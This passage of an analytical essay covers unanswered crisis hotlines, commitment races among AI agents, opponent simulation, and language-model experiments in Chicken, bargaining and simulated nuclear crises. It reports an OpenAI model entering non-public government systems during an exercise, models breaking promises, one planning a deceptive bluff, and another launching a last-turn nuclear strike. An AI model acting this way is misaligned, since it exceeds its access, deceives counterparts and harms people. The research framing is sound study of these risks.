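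China has been harder to reach. It agreed to a presidential hotline with the United States in 1997. In 2001 a Chinese fighter crashed into an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. According to the research institute Pacific Forum, nobody used the hotline, and China didn't answer any calls for 24 hours. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said that the few times the Americans had used a hotline to China, it had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours".

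American officials again had trouble reaching Beijing in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. In *A Crisis in Communication*, Chen (2023) writes that Beijing consistently refuses American calls during crises. He argues that the two countries need some trust before a hotline can work, and that they should reserve it for real emergencies.

A caller cannot tell from the ringing why nobody answers. But how a government should act before and after the call depends on the possible reasons.

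| Possible reason for silence | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The government wants to leave the other side with the last clear chance | It has already taken up its position, makes its silence obvious and answers once the other side gives way |
| Its officials can't agree, or none dares to speak first | It doesn't answer friendly governments either, and starts talking after its leaders have met |
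| It is afraid of giving something away | It ignores the telephone but replies in writing once it has had time to prepare |
| It is protesting | It names a grievance and cancels routine talks as well |

Records of what Chinese officials said to one another while the calls went unanswered would be better evidence than any of this. Without them, the silence of 2001 looks most like paralysis or caution, because the collision had already happened and a day without contact couldn't win China a concession it hadn't yet asked for. China then began to talk and demanded an apology. In 2023 its defence ministry described its silence as a protest, saying that the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

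Campbell argued that Beijing could do better if it wanted to, pointing to the hotlines China had agreed to establish with Vietnam and the Philippines (Delaney, *China should set up US communication channels like it offered other countries*). These agreements make it less likely that China is unable to run a hotline. But they don't show that anyone will answer in a crisis, since China had an agreement with the United States too.

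China might also have a longer-term reason not to answer. If American captains near its coast count on a telephone call to settle any accident, their voyages are riskier when China might not pick up, and China may hope that the United States will send fewer ships. This would be another threat that leaves something to chance. The United States continued its surveillance flights after 2001, so if this was China's plan, it hadn't worked by then.

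North Korea's motives are easier to read because it often announces that it will stop answering. In June 2020 it said it was cutting its communication lines to South Korea because activists there were sending propaganda leaflets across the border. A week later it blew up the two countries' liaison office. It restored the lines in July 2021 but stopped answering again two weeks later, when South Korea and the United States were preparing for military exercises. Both silences were protests, and the first may have helped persuade South Korea's parliament to ban the leaflets in December 2020, although the demolition and the threats that came with it probably had more influence.

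### A line for accidents with AI

The United States and China are setting up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, and named mistrust as one of the obstacles.

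Both governments announced the channel a few days later, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that China also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

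Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the U.S.-China AI incident channel as a plan in a speech on 10 November, covered by EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger a warning, or what should happen after one. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without a shared understanding of these points, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

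In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. A government that finds a rival country's model in its systems has to decide whether somebody sent it there. A prompt call might help, but only if the government believes the caller, because a state that had sent the model deliberately would also have reason to say it was an accident.

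After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The people involved could act on a warning only if it reached them. In 1962, the notice about the signalling charges got as far as the Soviet Foreign Ministry.

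## Artificial agents that cannot receive messages

Schelling described a messenger who was useful because he couldn't get new instructions in time, and a collection agency that was useful because it kept debtors' pleas from reaching the company they owed. An artificial agent, meaning a program that bargains, trades or steers on someone's behalf, can do both jobs at once. It carries fixed instructions, and its owner can build it so that it can't receive pleas.

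Schelling had seen the same advantage in diplomacy. American negotiators who are free to settle a tariff as they think best may end up conceding, because their foreign partners expect them to prefer a concession to a breakdown in talks. If a law fixes their position and Congress won't meet again in time to change it, the partners have to deal with that position.

Narrow instructions can also protect a negotiator from threats. Suppose two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's representatives are authorized to discuss only cheese and cars, the first country has to make its threat on another occasion. Likewise, nobody can extort anything from a purchasing program that processes only prices and quantities, although it may still be possible to threaten the program's owner.

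### Deaf, bound, or not reading

Some programs have no input channel. Such a program posts a bid or sends a vehicle down a road, and nothing another agent transmits can affect what it does next. Being unreachable doesn't commit the program to its course, because its owner may have built it to swerve.

A program with a fixed mandate may receive and correctly process every message, but it is still committed because its instructions stay the same until the task ends. The other party will therefore look for whoever can change the mandate. If the owner can cancel the task from his phone, the other party will call him, just as Schelling's seller went to the third person who held the buyer's bet.

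A program may also leave the other agent's messages or code unread even though it could read them, like the students in Copenhagen who refused to look at a demand. This helps its owner only if the other party believes the program isn't reading them. The program could look in secret at any time, like someone wearing glasses that are black outside and clear inside. Its owner can make it unable to read incoming messages by destroying the key that decrypts them.

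However, cutting off messages may not be enough to keep an agent from responding to its opponent's commitment. The agent can sometimes predict that commitment from the opponent's code, or from what is generally known about programs of that kind.

### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents may hurry to commit before they know enough if they choose only by expected consequences and attach no importance to how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them interact, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

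Which agent commits itself "first" depends on how much each had learned about the other when it did so, not on the date. Suppose one agent commits itself on Monday, and a second does the same on Friday without having learned or worked out anything about the first. Monday's commitment could not have deterred the second agent, just as a letter still in the post could not have deterred the seller. If the first agent is still free to yield when it discovers that the second has committed itself, it will. An agent can therefore gain by committing itself before it learns about its rivals, and they have the same reason to do so.

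If they all do, they can commit themselves to a disastrous outcome. Kokotajlo imagines two highly capable AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above what the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they fight an all-out war.

Two reasonable rules for dividing a resource can clash. Suppose agents A and B have to share a computer for ten days. A gains 1 point from each day it gets. B gains 2 points a day but has only five days' work to do. The Nash solution is the division with the highest product of the two gains, which is five days each (5 × 10 = 50). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Each could have gained 10 points, so A gets six and two-thirds days and B gets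 three and a third, and each gains 6.67 points. Each agent could sincerely adopt the rule that favours it. If both are then committed to fighting for their shares, those shares add up to eleven and two-thirds days when only ten are available.

Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit before they are clever enough to see this coming and choose a better commitment, so a system clever enough to be dangerous may already have made a bad one. The agents would all benefit from learning more first, but each would benefit from committing while the others were still learning.

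Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. People can't easily bind themselves for life, but a program might do so by altering its own code, and others might be able to check the alteration. Powerful systems may also be harder to punish and care less about their reputations. A friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents, as a toddler, that she would hold her breath until they gave her sweets. He asks readers to imagine how that would have gone if she could have committed herself to it.

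A third objection is that a system gullible enough to accept "commit now, before it's too late" would accept many other bad arguments of that form, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. His argument is strongest for agents that meet once, with high stakes and no custom to follow.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by making itself deliberately unreachable, refusing to simulate the other party until it had committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made a narrower claim, that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Even without the flaw, refusing to simulate would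 have protected an agent only from being pushed around. If both agents refuse, each commits without knowing what the other has committed to, so their commitments can still conflict.

### When many owners have the same idea

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people buy. This is especially true of unreachable agents. Suppose a share *x* of agents are unreachable and always go straight. The rest are responsive. They recognise an unreachable agent in time and yield to it, and they give way to one another. Agents meet at random and get the same payoffs as the two cars.

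If *x* is the share of agents that are unreachable, an unreachable agent gets 4 when it meets a responsive one and 0 when it meets another unreachable one, so it averages 4(1 − *x*). A responsive agent gets 1 when it meets an unreachable one and 3 when it meets another responsive one, so it averages *x* + 3(1 − *x*).

| Share unreachable | Unreachable agents average | Responsive agents average | All agents average | Meetings that end in collision |
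|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.88 | 1% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.63 | 6% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 56% |

The first owner to deploy an unreachable agent gets almost 4 instead of 3. Other owners gain by doing the same until half of all agents are unreachable. At that point, a quarter of meetings end in collision, and owners of both kinds of agent average 2, when they would have had 3 if every agent had stayed responsive. If more than half are unreachable, responsive agents do better and owners switch back.

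These figures are the same as in the equilibrium where two drivers choose at random. A responsive agent meets an unreachable agent half the time, which has the same effect even though no agent here chooses at random.

Worse collisions make unreachable agents rarer. If a collision's payoff is −98 instead of 0, unreachable agents lose their advantage once they make up one percent of the population. Collisions then occur once in 10,000 meetings, and the average payoff is 2.98. But this works only if owners bear the losses from their agents' collisions. If insurers or bystanders bear them instead, so that an owner still counts a collision as 0, half of all agents will end up unreachable however bad the collisions are.

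The example also assumes that responsive agents never mistake an unreachable agent for one of their own kind, that owners notice which design earns more and can switch, that no agent has a reputation, and that nobody takes revenge. Its most doubtful assumption is that responsive agents always give way to one another, since each could gain by going straight. If they settled each meeting by a coin toss, with one going and the other yielding, each would average 2.5 in those meetings. Unreachable agents would then spread until they were 60 percent of the population, and 36 percent of meetings would end in collision.

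### Commitments with a condition attached

One remedy is to make commitments conditional. The buyer in Schelling's story could write "$16,000, cross my heart, unless you have already sworn". If the two letters cross and both contain such a clause, neither oath is binding and the two can resume bargaining. But the buyer with no address couldn't use the clause, because he would never find out whether it applied. An agent with a conditional commitment must still be able to receive at least one fact about the other party.

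The clause prevents a collision, but it doesn't stop people from profiting from an unconditional oath. To prevent that, responsive agents would sometimes have to refuse to yield. Suppose they go straight against unreachable agents with probability *q*. The first owner of an unreachable agent then averages 4(1 − *q*), which is less than the 3 he would get with a responsive one when *q* is above 1/4. At *q* = 1/4, a responsive agent's average against an unreachable one falls from 1 to 0.75. This loss has little effect on its overall average while unreachable agents are rare, and they stay rare if the policy works.

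Refusing to yield has the same problem as a ban on ransoms. It can influence owners who are still deciding what to build, but not an agent already on the road. Each responsive agent would do better to yield every time and let others resist. Some agents will also be unreachable because a receiver has broken, and colliding with those does not deter anyone.

The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer propose a more ambitious idea, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. The owners don't change how their agents bargain, but they arrange beforehand to replace the worst outcomes with milder ones. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. This one is safe because it doesn't depend on predicting who would have won the bargaining.

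For example, two owners might fit their vehicles with emergency brakes that work only when both agents have gone straight, so that each owner loses some time and has scratched paint, but nobody dies. If this outcome is worth 0.8 instead of 0, and each agent still goes straight half the time, the average rises from 2 to 2.2. No outcome is worse than before, so the brakes do no harm whether the agents would have chosen at random or one would always have yielded.

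The agents must keep acting as if the collision were real. If they took the brakes into account, each would go straight five times in six, and the average payoff would fall to 1.33. Each owner therefore needs to be confident that the other hasn't made his agent more aggressive since the brakes were installed. The owners can settle this before their agents leave, even if nobody can contact the agents afterwards. The arrangement still doesn't determine who gets 4 and who gets 1.

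### Agents that can simulate their opponents

Anyone with a copy of a program's code can run it to see what it does, which isn't possible with a human bargainer. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and then choose the best reply. The simulation is accurate, and the simulated program can't distinguish it from the real encounter.

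Simulation can help both sides when the obstacle is mistrust. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI manage it. An honest AI would earn a profit of $50,000, which Alice and the company would share equally, while a dishonest one would take everything. Without simulation, Alice expects to be robbed and keeps her money in the bank. If she can have a programmer simulate the AI for $7,000, then in one equilibrium she does so five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking, while the company cheats 7 percent of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

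If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would run it just as often, but the company would cheat only 1 percent of the time. She has to check often enough to make cheating unprofitable, and that frequency doesn't depend on what she pays for the simulation.

In other games the player who can simulate does worse. Kovařík and his co-authors illustrate this with the following payoffs, the simulator's first.

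| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses left, which is better for him whatever the simulator does. She responds with down and gets 2, while he gets 1. But if he knows that she will simulate him, he can choose right. Her best reply is then up, which gives her 1 and him 2. When simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria. If somebody pays her even a little to simulate him, only the equilibrium that is worse for her remains.

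The same thing happens in Chicken. If A gets a small payment for simulating B, A will always do it, so B's owner can send a program that goes straight every time. A sees this and yields, getting 1 plus the payment. Kovařík and colleagues write that this could be bad, neutral or good for the simulator, depending on how the game would otherwise have gone. In Chicken it can't be good unless the payment is large, because a driver in the random equilibrium always averages more than a driver who is certain to yield.

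When simulating B slightly lowers A's payoff, there is still an equilibrium in which B yields and A goes straight without simulating B. A's ability to simulate B therefore hurts A only when B can rely on A to use it. An agent that visibly deletes its copy of its opponent's code gives up that ability for the same reason the students in Copenhagen refused to see a demand.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Kovařík and his colleagues describe two partners who would each earn 100 from a joint business. One of them would protect the account holding the money with a password. If the other can simulate him choosing the password, she will steal the money. He foresees this and never starts the business, so both would prefer that she couldn't simulate him.

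A program can hide its exact move by using a source of randomness that no simulation reproduces. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), the simulator learns only how likely each move is. In a game like Alice's, this removes the benefit of simulation. The company can replace an honest robot with one that cheats as often as Alice will tolerate once she has paid for the simulation. She then earns too little to cover the simulation's cost, so she doesn't simulate, and the company has no reason to be honest.

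Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially, because the company would then lose her full trust if the robot cheated too much. It can also help where privacy matters, since a random password stays secret. In Chicken, a program that its opponent is certain to simulate does best by going straight every time, so randomness makes no difference to it.

All this assumes that only one side can simulate the other. If two programs simulate each other, each may have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on endlessly. Open-source game theory studies such cases. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reports experiments with simple programs that have partial information about each other's code. The programs cooperated more when they could see more of the code. Whether that is desirable depends on the game, because cooperation can help drivers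 avoid a crash but can also help firms fix prices.

### Language models in conflict

Many artificial agents now run on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and researchers have had these models play a wide range of games. The experiments described here test parts of the argument, but none tests Schelling's asymmetry, in which one player visibly can't receive messages and the other can still respond.

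*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about dangerous dilemmas, including 379 with the structure of Chicken. Each model played against a copy of itself. Both copies gave way in 77 percent of the Chicken stories on average, in around 90 percent for the best models, and in little more than a third for the smallest Qwen model. Adding the payoffs to stories with the structure of Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma made the models more self-interested on average, so an agent's willingness to yield can depend on how the situation is described to it.

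The researchers then told six of the models that the other party had signed a binding contract to give way. Collisions in Chicken rose from 6 to 38 percent. A private message promising to give way raised them to 26 percent. The models evidently recognised that going straight is the better move against somebody who will yield. But each copy was told that the other had signed, and neither was actually bound. If the contracts had been real, both would have given way. The result shows how models treat a party who has promised to swerve, but it doesn't test Schelling's tactic, which depends on how they treat a party who can't.

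*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also includes Chicken and a version with a heavier penalty for collisions, but the players choose simultaneously and can't commit themselves. In the standoff in *Self-Driving Negotiator*, the tested model always plays the driver who can still respond, so the test can't show whether a model would make itself unreachable.

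In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then acted. Each chose an action before seeing the other's, so neither could respond to the other's action until the next turn.

Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that runs from alerts and threats to actual use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. In some scenarios, the models were told that a leader who backed down would lose his allies or his regime, which may have made yielding seem worse than a collision. If so, those crises weren't games of Chicken, as Zagare and Kilgour argued of real crises.

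The simulation sometimes represented an accident by replacing a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident. After one such accident, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its opponent now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to bluff, using that impression to keep the territory it had gained.

Deadlines changed behaviour more than anything else. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on what was effectively the last turn. An accident turned the attack into all-out war. Its opponent had expected a conventional offensive. An attack on the last turn leaves the victim no chance to reply, but it can't deter anybody, just as China's hidden army couldn't in 1950.

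The closest evidence that ignorance can be an advantage comes from bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models negotiated a price, and in some trials one side didn't know the other's limit. The uninformed side opened with a demand the other couldn't accept in about two-thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both were fully informed. It later conceded more but still finished ahead. *Used Car Salesbots?* compares this ignorance to a commitment and cites Schelling's remark that weakness is often strength in bargaining.

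The experiment also had a version without written messages, in which GPT-5.2 saw only its opponent's offers. Removing the messages cut the uninformed buyer's advantage by about half and had no clear effect on the uninformed seller's, so at least part of the benefit came from the offers alone. But not knowing an opponent's limit is different from being unable to hear the opponent, and these players received every offer and adjusted to it.

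The informed side in the price negotiations may have lost because it handled its knowledge badly, not because the other side's ignorance made that side firm. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models that knew what the other side wanted tended to offer it without getting anything in return. If so, the uninformed side's advantage should shrink as models become better negotiators, unlike the advantage of Schelling's travelling buyer, which depends on an opponent who reasons well.

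Other experiments cut off communication for both players. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) used a game of surprise attack and found that public messages reduced war overall, although nearly half of GPT-5's messages openly referred to dominance or striking first. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compared versions of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with and without communication. In this game, defecting is better for a player whatever the other does. Neither design makes one player unable to receive messages while the other can still adjust. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents with a hidden aim recognise one another on a shared channel, but every agent could read every message.

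A direct test could borrow the design from Copenhagen. Two models would play Chicken, with one model's incoming channel switched on or off and the other model either aware of this or not. In a further condition, the model that cannot receive messages would also be bound to go straight. If the earlier arithmetic is right, being unable to receive messages should give a model no reliable advantage by itself, and should cause collisions when the opponent doesn't know about it. The opponent should regularly swerve only when the model is also visibly bound to go straight. The experimenters would also have to let some models choose their own condition, since the commitment race is about whether agents would cut themselves off without being instructed to.

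### Proving that nobody is listening

An agent's own statement that it can't receive messages is weak evidence. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but did so 61.9 percent of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which resembles Chicken with more players because someone has to make a sacrifice and everyone would prefer it to be someone else. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models readily break public promises when they benefit from doing so. The experimenters wrote those promises, however, and a model might take its own more seriously.

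Watching how the agent behaves can't prove that it is unreachable either. A single reply would show that it can receive messages, but an agent that ignores every message may still be reading them. A tester could send offers so good that any agent able to read them should accept, but an agent that recognises the test can ignore those too.

Inspecting the code is better, provided that the inspected program is the one running in the vehicle. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake code or change it after sharing it. The usual way to check a distant machine is to send it a fresh random number and ask for a signed reply, which proves that the reply isn't an old recording. An agent with no input channel can't receive the number, so any agent that passes this check must be able to receive input.

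The proof therefore has to come from another source. An independent inspector could examine the machine, seal it and vouch for it, or special hardware could broadcast signed and dated statements of which program it is running and which connections it has disabled. The code of an agent built on a language model reveals little by itself about what the agent will do. The work on open-source game theory suggests that tools for interpreting a model's internal computation could help other agents predict its behaviour, but this is still a hope.

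An inspector would also have to check whether the owner can recall the agent, because anyone who can reach the owner could then reach the agent through him. To rule this out, the owner would have to give up the means of recall until the task ends, which is a lot to ask when the agent may be about to destroy his property. Even then, the inspector would have established only that the agent is unreachable, and the other party also needs to know that it will hold its course.

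When a collision would be terrible, though, an owner may not need to prove that its agent cannot receive messages. If a collision has a payoff of −98, an opponent should yield unless it is more than 97 percent sure that the agent can still respond. A plausible claim that the agent cannot receive messages would then be enough, and even owners of responsive agents would have good reason to make it.
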